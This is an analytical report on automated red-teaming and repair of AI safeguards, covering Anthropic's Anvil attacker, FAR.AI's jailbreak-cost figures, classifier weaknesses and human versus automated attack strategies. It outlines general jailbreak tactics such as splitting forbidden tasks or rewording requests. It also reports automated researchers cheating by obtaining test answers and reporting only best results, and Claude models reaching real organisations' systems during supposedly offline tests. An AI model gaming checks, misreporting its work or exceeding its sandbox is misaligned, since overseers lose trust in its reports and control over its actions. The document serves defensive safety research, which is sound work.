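Anthropic measured attack effort in requests on its own models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, a July 2026 press release from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives the cost in dollars of attacking four companies' models. It describes a search that combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks per model. FAR.AI counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemical weapons.

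A universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it put the cost for those models above $14,200. That lower limit depends on how long FAR.AI kept searching.

This is independent evidence that safeguards can make known attacks much harder to carry out. It is consistent with Anvil's success against Anthropic's classifiers, because FAR.AI used only documented techniques and deliberately set a modest standard. A developer could pass FAR.AI's test and still fail quickly against an attacker that adapts.

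### Whether stronger models help attack or defence more

Anthropic found that Anvil usually gets past safeguards more often when a stronger Claude model runs it. Each new model therefore improves the red team without any new work on Anvil. Whether it also improves the company's overall security depends on who else can use a comparable model to attack and whether the classifiers improve as quickly.

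Claude's safeguards protect it partly by preventing people from using Claude to attack it. Anthropic can run Anvil on a model with the safeguards off, but an outsider would have difficulty building the same system with an ordinary Claude account. When Anthropic switched on the safeguards of the model that wrote the attacks, the safeguards blocked 97% of the red-teaming sessions, 85% of them at the first request.

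This protection has two weaknesses. An attacker can use an open model without safeguards, which will probably be weaker than Anthropic's best model but will improve with time. An attacker could also find a jailbreak that gets the attacking model to cooperate, then use that model to search for other jailbreaks. Anthropic's lead over outsiders is therefore temporary, and the company has to repair the failures its strongest automated attacker finds before outsiders have one of similar strength.

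Better open models can cancel the gain from a classifier update. Suppose an update triples the number of requests that today's attackers need, from 3,000 to 9,000. If attackers using next year's open models need only a third as many requests, they will be back at 3,000. The update was still worth making, because without it they would need only 1,000. But the company would have to keep making such updates to hold the number at 3,000 as open models improve.

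A classifier does not automatically get stronger when the model it protects does. A classifier that reads every exchange must use little compute, so developers tend to build it from small models or probes. As the protected model becomes more capable, each successful jailbreak becomes more useful to a criminal.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a defence in which Anthropic asks Claude, after each response, to assess whether the conversation was harmful. Claude has already processed the conversation, so the assessment takes little extra computation, and it gets better as the models improve. On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has uncovered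 large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

Self-assessment comes after the answer, so on its own it detects misuse but does not prevent it. A false positive rate of 1% is acceptable for deciding what to review first but would be high for blocking. The percentages also measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't reflect any harm that both missed. A conversation that has misled Claude might also mislead its assessment. An adaptive attacker such as Anvil could test how often this happens.

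Current evidence suggests that a stronger model helps attack more directly than defense. Anvil improves as soon as Anthropic replaces the model that runs it, whereas someone must train and test a new classifier before the defense improves. The developer can benefit from this because it has the strongest attacker first, but only if it can repair failures as fast as it now finds them.

### Automating the repair

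If Anvil finds in two days what people took weeks to find, the blue team may become the slow part of the cycle. Late in 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse were not strong enough, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. The company also moved more than 100 additional technical employees to safety-related projects. Two experiments from the second half of that year tried to automate repairs instead.

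#### Anthropic's automated researchers

In August 2026 Anthropic had Claude repair ten kinds of failure in other models, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter users or agree with them). For each kind, Claude searched the literature, proposed a method and training data, trained the model, tested it and started again. Claude was not allowed to use methods that made the model less capable, or to simply train the model to copy Claude's own behaviour. A monitoring agent read every proposed method before Claude could run it.

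Anthropic measured success as the share of the safety gap closed:

share closed = (score after repair − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

When Claude repaired deception in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, it closed an average of 85% of the gap between the model's score and a perfect score. For example, a repair that raised a score from 60 to 94 out of 100 would close 34 of the 40 missing points, or 85%. Across all ten failures, the share ranged from 26% to 96%.

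Six experienced safety researchers proposed methods for deception that closed 20% of the gap on average. They had at most eight hours and could not test and revise their proposals, while Claude made over 150 attempts in one run. Anthropic therefore does not treat this as a direct comparison. It suggests that Claude could identify promising methods for people to refine.

After so many attempts, the best benchmark score will partly reflect luck or a method that suits only that benchmark. Anthropic checked for this with benchmarks that Claude had never seen and with Petri, a tool that simulates hostile multi-turn conversations. The best methods also worked in these tests, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those Claude had practised on. These repairs therefore generalised, unlike many of the earlier examples, although the tests did not include an attacker that studied each repaired model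 and adapted to it.

Anthropic also tested whether a weaker model could repair a stronger one. It gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The winning solution used just over 2,000 training examples. If this holds up, a blue team would not need a model as strong as the one it defends, which would make it easier for defence to keep pace.

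The automated researchers sometimes cheated, for example by obtaining test answers or reporting only their best results. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed about 1,600 records of their work and found attempts to cheat in 39, or 2.4%. Anthropic thinks the review caught most cases because the models still tend to reveal plans to cheat in their reasoning, but warns that future models may not. In a hardening cycle, a dishonest repair is worse than a failed one because the measured attack success rate falls and the blue team moves on.

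Anthropic also notes that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and that the repairs may have damaged abilities nobody measured. It did not test whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, as they would have to in repeated rounds.

#### A small hill-climbing experiment

Anthropic's post on Anvil inspired a smaller test, which appeared on the forum LessWrong a few days later. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) asked GPT 6.1 Sol to repair a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B from which someone had removed the tendency to refuse harmful requests. In hill-climbing, an agent makes a change, keeps it if the score rises, and builds on what it has learned.

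The agent had 12 hours, one graphics processor and 338 development questions that it could use as often as it liked. It wrote examples of good behaviour and trained the model to imitate them. Each attempt started again from the damaged model, so the agent could improve its results only by writing better examples, not by training the same copy for longer. Skye and Eam kept another 337 questions for the final test. A third model, GPT-6 Luna, judged every answer three times.

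The model scored higher for withholding harmful help, answering harmless requests, and giving good reasons and safe alternatives. The agent had to reject versions with certain faults regardless of score, such as a refusal rate on harmless requests more than five percentage points above the damaged model's.

The table gives the results on the held-out questions.

| | Google's release | Damaged model | Repaired model |
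|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score, out of 100 | 79.5 | 45.5 | 93.3 |
| Judgements that found harmful help | 3.9% | 70.9% | 0.2% |
| Judgements that found a harmless request refused | 2.3% | 0% | 7.2% |

The repaired model gave less harmful help than Google's own release, but its refusal rate rose by 7.2 points, which exceeded the five-point limit. Without held-out questions, the agent would have appeared to meet every condition. Whether the model passes also depends on the baseline. The 7.2-point increase is relative to the damaged model, which refused nothing. Relative to Google's release, the increase was 4.9 points, which would just have passed.

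The held-out questions came from the same two public collections as the development questions, XSTest and StrongREJECT, so they were new to the agent but similar in kind. The experiment shows that an agent can restore ordinary refusals in half a day, but it didn't test whether the repaired model resists jailbreaks, because no attacker tried to get past the repair. Skye and Eam warn that an agent can learn to exploit the score, and recommend tests with unfamiliar kinds of scenario, other models and human reviewers. An attacker like Anvil could supply some of those tests after each repair, as long as the repairing agent hasn't already practiced on its attacks.

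## What people learn by attacking that documents do not carry

Attacking systems may teach people to invent new attacks in a way that reading reports and checklists does not. That would give a company a reason to keep paying human testers once Anvil can attack a new classifier in hours, even though it already has their reports, their recorded attacks and a list of the repairs. Each round would then make testers more skilled as well as producing data and tools, which would support the flywheel claim. The company would also lose part of what earlier rounds had produced whenever an experienced tester resigned.

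This claim concerns only kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet, so it is narrower than the common observation that experience helps. Experienced testers probably repeat known attacks faster than beginners, but software can repeat them faster still.

### What a red team can write down

After the first round on the e-mail assistant, the red team can record the 40 attacks that worked, what caused each failure and how the blue team repaired it. A new tester who reads the report can check the next version for the same faults on the first day.

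Suppose the assistant can also save notes about a customer's preferences, and a stranger's message leads it to save a false one. The assistant doesn't forward or delete anything, so the test counts the attack as a failure. A week later, the assistant relies on the note and sends an invoice to the wrong person. The log of the original test contains the note, but the checklist only covered forbidden actions. To catch this, someone has to read the log, notice that the note is strange and consider what it could lead to.

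Once somebody has done that, the red team can add saved notes to the checklist, and every later tester benefits without having to notice anything. People disagree about whether someone who has only read the written record would be as likely to notice the next unlisted failure as someone who has spent months attacking.

### Tacit knowledge in laboratories

The sociologist Harry Collins (2001) credits the physical chemist Michael Polanyi with the idea that scientists have "tacit knowledge". One of Polanyi's examples was recognising a face, which most people can do but cannot explain. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* gives a definition by Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who study the sociology of technology. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that somebody has put into words or symbols, so people can pass it on in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that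 nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can.

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, for which good written descriptions existed. An online introduction to his work, *Collins*, quotes his finding that no scientist built a working laser from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had talked to people who knew how to build one, and advice from a go-between who had never built one was not enough.

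In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explains that one thing the readers had missed was that the wire from a large capacitor to the laser's top electrode had to be short. A long wire has too much inductance, which slows the surge of current. Visitors to a working laboratory saw a complicated metal frame that held the heavy capacitor close to the electrode, and built one like it. Those who had only a circuit diagram put the capacitor on the bench, where it seemed to belong, and their lasers didn't work.

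Collins could later state the missing fact in one sentence. The knowledge had been tacit only because nobody had realised it needed saying. Much of what a red team knows may be like this, in which case a better report would convey it. The claim that attackers learn things documents cannot convey requires a skill that even an excellent report would not pass on.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue from the history of nuclear weapons and designers' recollections that each generation of designers learns judgement from the people before it. If design work stopped and nobody trained successors, a later team would have to reinvent much of that work, even with the old documents. In The Independent, they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because designing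 the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually had several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes an American experiment of the 1960s in which the Livermore laboratory chose three young physicists because they knew little about nuclear weapons, and asked them to produce a credible design from unclassified information alone. They succeeded, so capable readers can get further without a teacher than the laser study suggests. But they never had to build the bomb, and building was the stage at which Collins's laser builders had failed.

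Neither history settles the question about red teams. The laser builders were copying an existing device, while the claim about attackers concerns inventing something new. The builders also got poor feedback, since it is hard to tell why a laser doesn't work. A tester, however, can send a chatbot hundreds of messages in a day and read a reply to each, so someone who starts with only a report can begin practising at once and may soon catch up.

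### The US Navy's fighter school

In air combat, people have practised against a simulated enemy and others have counted the results. By 1968 the US Navy was unhappy with its fighters' record over North Vietnam. A review led by Captain Frank Ault recommended changes to the missiles, their maintenance and crew training. In 1969 the Navy opened the Fighter Weapons School in California, better known as Topgun. Instructors flew small aircraft that handled like the enemy's MiGs. Students fought them repeatedly and reviewed each fight afterwards. After graduating, they returned to their squadrons to teach the others.

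The exchange ratio is the number of enemy aircraft shot down for each aircraft lost in air combat. Estimates of the Navy's ratio in Vietnam before the bombing halt of 1968 range from about 2.4 to 3.7, but the figure usually given for the period after large-scale fighting resumed is 12 or 13. The US Air Force flew the same main fighter but had no school comparable to the Navy's at the time, and its ratio stayed at roughly two to one.

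The comparison with the Air Force makes it harder to attribute the improvement to a general decline in the enemy's pilots, but other explanations remain. The Navy had acted on Ault's advice about missiles as well as training, and radar operators on ships were giving Navy crews better warning. The two services also flew in different areas and met different mixes of MiGs. The numbers are small too. A ratio of 12.5 could come from 25 victories and two losses, and two more losses would have halved it.

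The school taught written tactics alongside the practice flights, so even if it deserves most of the credit, its success can't show how well pilots would have done after reading the same tactics and flying ordinary exercises. Its success is still evidence for training against a realistic opponent.

### Fifty-four kinds of attack

The best evidence on inventiveness in attacks on AI comes from the biology tests in which Anthropic compared Anvil with bounty hunters. 智东西 reports that researchers sampled both sides' attack records, had Claude describe the methods in them, and grouped the methods into 54 kinds of strategy. Each kind received a score, with higher scores for better results.

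| Found by | Kinds of strategy | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 30 | Anvil's average was higher on 21 |
| People only | 18 | Median 0.38 |
| Anvil only | 6 | Median 0.65 |

People used 48 of the 54 kinds of attack and Anvil used 36, so 18 kinds came only from people and 6 only from Anvil. Anvil still won nearly every comparison of severity, but a company that had replaced its bounty hunters with it would have had no examples of those 18 kinds. In the cybersecurity tests, most of Anvil's attacks either split a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts or reworded or translated one request until a version got through.

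智东西 concludes that Anvil can reproduce most of the human methods, carry out many of them better, and find routes that people missed. The figures support this, but Anvil reproduced only 30 of the 48 human methods.

The median for the human-only kinds may be low because those strategies are weak, in which case Anvil missed little by not using them. It may also be low because people carried out good ideas less well than Anvil would have. The shared kinds give some support to the second explanation, since Anvil usually got better results from the same idea. If neither side had an advantage, one or the other would still do better on at least 21 of the 30 shared kinds about 4% of the time, so the difference is probably not just luck, although related strategies aren't fully independent tests.

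Anthropic could find out by giving Anvil a short description of each of the 18 kinds as a starting strategy. If their median score then rose from 0.38 to, say, 0.65, a few written sentences would have been enough to pass on the ideas, and the people's contribution would have been coming up with them. If the scores stayed low, the strategies might be weak, or the descriptions might have left out what made them work.

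Even a weak strategy can be worth finding. In the tests by CAISI and AISI that Anthropic described in 2025, an automated attacker turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one. If people supply unusual ideas and machines develop them, they might therefore find more together than either would alone.

#### What the count leaves open

The comparison shows that a group of people produced a wider range of attacks than Anvil did, but not that an individual tester is more inventive. Twenty people with three ideas each could produce a far wider range than one person with ten. The bounty hunters had different backgrounds and far more time, while Anvil ran copies of one model.

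Sampling can also make a kind of attack look exclusive when it isn't. If 1% of Anvil's sessions used some strategy, a sample of 100 sessions would have a 37% chance of missing it. The counts also depend on how Claude grouped the attacks. Dividing the human attacks slightly more finely would have produced more kinds without any new ideas. The median for Anvil's own kinds depends on the middle two of only six scores.

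Researchers can suggest Anvil's starting strategies, so some of the 30 shared kinds may be human inventions that reached it in writing. The count also isn't evidence that the testers learned the 18 human-only kinds through practice. They may have invented them after weeks of attacking, read about them elsewhere, or brought them from a previous job.

### What red teams say about their own work

Microsoft's red team gives people a similar role in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, which Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues published in January 2025. They say a red team can find new kinds of harm, whereas a benchmark measures harms already defined. They use automation to test more widely, but think people are still essential to judge answers on specialised subjects, understand other languages and cultures, and recognise how an answer might affect someone in distress. They also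 found that simple attacks written by hand often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones.

Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026), in *How Google Does It*, call a strong attacker mindset the most important asset of Google's AI red team and note that many attacks, including prompt injection, don't require advanced mathematics. They compare attacking an AI system to deceiving a person, because the same attack may work once and fail the next time. A jailbreak report often can't give steps that work on every vulnerable system, as a report on an ordinary software flaw can, so the next attacker has more to work out.

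These are experienced practitioners' conclusions about the value of experience, and neither account includes an experimental test of them. They are more useful as descriptions of how a red team can share what it learns with defenders.

Google's AI red team acts as a "sparring partner" for the company's defenders. Before an exercise, its members decide on an imagined attacker's identity, goals and resources. They often work with the company's traditional red team, which may break into an internal system so that the AI specialists can attack from there. The AI red team keeps a detailed log of the exercise, which protects live systems by leaving a trail that others can audit and helps defenders tell the exercise from a real attack. Afterwards, the two sides compare the log with what the defenders detected to see what they missed.

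Both teams learn more from that comparison than they would from a list of successful attacks. Suppose the red team on the e-mail assistant took 12 steps to reach the tax document and the blue team noticed only the ninth. When they go through the other 11 together, the blue team learns which signs it overlooked, and the red team learns which of its steps were visible. Google's team also writes up its exercises as attack narratives, which can include the order of events and the reasons for each choice. A table of results usually omits both.

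Majumdar and colleagues want a dedicated blue team to work with the red team from a system's development until its retirement. They describe red-teaming as a critical-thinking exercise and criticise the habit of treating it as a hunt for clever ways to embarrass a model. They think the red team should start before anyone builds the product, by asking whether it needs AI and how people might misuse it. Most attacks in a recorded library would be useless at that stage because there is no system to attack yet.

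The US Army's University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies at Fort Leavenworth trained officers and officials to question assumptions and argue for unpopular alternatives. Such courses suggest that some of the skill of thinking like an attacker can be taught, though a course with exercises is closer to practice than to reading.

### How much the record can pass on

Much of what once distinguished an expert attacker is now built into software. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes open toolkits with many named attack methods and hundreds of ways to transform a prompt. These toolkits have grown faster than any person can learn to use them, so developers have built agents to operate them. The operator states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent picks the methods, runs them, scores the results and writes a report.

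The security company Dreadnode tested such an agent on Meta's Llama Scout. One operator used it to run 674 attacks in pursuit of 68 harmful goals in about three hours. The reported attack success rate was 85%, though it is unclear from the article whether this is a share of attempts or of goals. The operator did not need to know how any of the methods worked, and to that extent a catalogue and an agent can replace years of experience.

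The result is weak evidence about hardened systems. Llama Scout was a mid-sized open model from April 2025, and Kimi 2.5 both wrote and judged the attacks. The agent used only three attack methods and five transformations. Testing every method and type of harm would take days. Dreadnode had also not formally compared the agent with expert human attackers. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, one of the agent's developers, thinks skilled people are still better at long chains of reasoning, at deception that depends on context, and at attacking new kinds of system with little history of attacks. His interest in promoting the agent makes this concession more credible.

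His last example matters most for the claim. A catalogue helps most where many people have already attacked similar systems. But when a company gives its assistant a new ability, the relevant part of the catalogue may be empty, so someone has to write the first entries.

Anvil found six kinds of strategy that did not appear in the human sample, which weakens this defence of human skill. It can also use Anthropic's library of recorded sessions to start from strategies that have already worked.

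A trained attacker such as GPT-Red blurs the distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge. Its skill is in its weights, and nobody has put it into words. Yet OpenAI can store the weights in a file and copy them exactly, which no one can do with an experienced designer of lasers or bombs. So even if practice teaches something that no report contains, a model could do the practising instead of a person. The main doubt about this solution is the loss of variety that Tava measured, since every copy of an attacker that has stopped inventing new attacks will have the same narrow habits.

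Automated attacks also produce findings that take a different kind of experience to interpret. Help Net Security warns that a screen showing 232 critical findings is easy to mistake for security. Someone must decide which findings are real, which matter in this product, and which are the judge's mistakes. Testers who have carried out attacks by hand may be better at this, but again the only evidence is practitioners' reports.

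### How to test the claim

The successes of experienced attackers don't show whether practice matters. Redwood's researchers and the government testers who worked with Anthropic had advantages besides experience, and the bounty hunters were compared with Anvil, not with a person who had only read the reports.

A controlled comparison would randomly divide testers of similar background into two groups. Everyone would receive the complete record of earlier rounds. For 40 hours, one group would study the record with worked examples, while the other attacked an old version of the system. Both groups would then have 40 hours to attack a new system neither had seen. Judges who didn't know which group a tester belonged to would count the failures each tester found that were of kinds not in the record.

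If the practised group found nine new kinds of attack and the briefed group found four, that would support the claim. But if that was the gap after ten hours and the groups were level after 40, practice would have given only a head start, and the company could replace a departing expert with a good report and an extra week. A third group with practice but no record would also be useful, because a long list of known attacks might keep people from thinking of others.

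Until such a trial gives a clear result, it is reasonable to think that practice helps, but less reasonable to assume that the benefit is large or that only people can gain it. A company can act without certainty, because keeping a few practised attackers costs little compared with training a model.

### Keeping the skill alive

The most obvious threat to human skill is that people stop attacking. Gusterson (2005) describes how US weapons laboratories, after the country ended nuclear tests, had to use simulations and old data to train new scientists on devices they could not test. A red team could end up in a similar position if Anvil made every attack and the team only read the results. Its current members would still recognise the kinds of failure they knew from earlier years, but their successors would never have found a failure themselves. The company can prevent this by reserving some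 hours in each round for attacks by hand, preferably on new features that no library covers.

Rotation brings in people who don't share the team's habits, but they need time to learn. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* estimates that specialists in a field and in language models must together spend more than 100 hours with a model to understand what it can do in that field. If departing testers overlap with their replacements for a few weeks, the replacements can watch how they choose what to try, as Collins's successful laser builders did when they visited a working laboratory. Rotation also limits how long anyone works with disturbing material, which Majumdar and colleagues list among the causes of psychological harm to red-teamers.

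Outsiders add knowledge that a company can't get by rotating its own staff. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) presents Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, which works with universities, independent researchers and regional experts to identify new risks. A tester who grew up with a language may notice a harmful meaning that is missing from a translation. The variety of the people involved probably also helps explain why there were 18 kinds of strategy that only people found.

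Defenders should also take a turn at attacking. An engineer who has spent a day trying to get past the company's screening model will probably write a different repair from one who has only read a ticket, and will find it easier to judge whether the repair blocks one attack or fixes its cause. Attackers can learn as much from spending a week on repairs, because they see which findings the defenders could use and which were too vague to act on.

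Realistic exercises can also reach systems outside the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained access to three real organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection.
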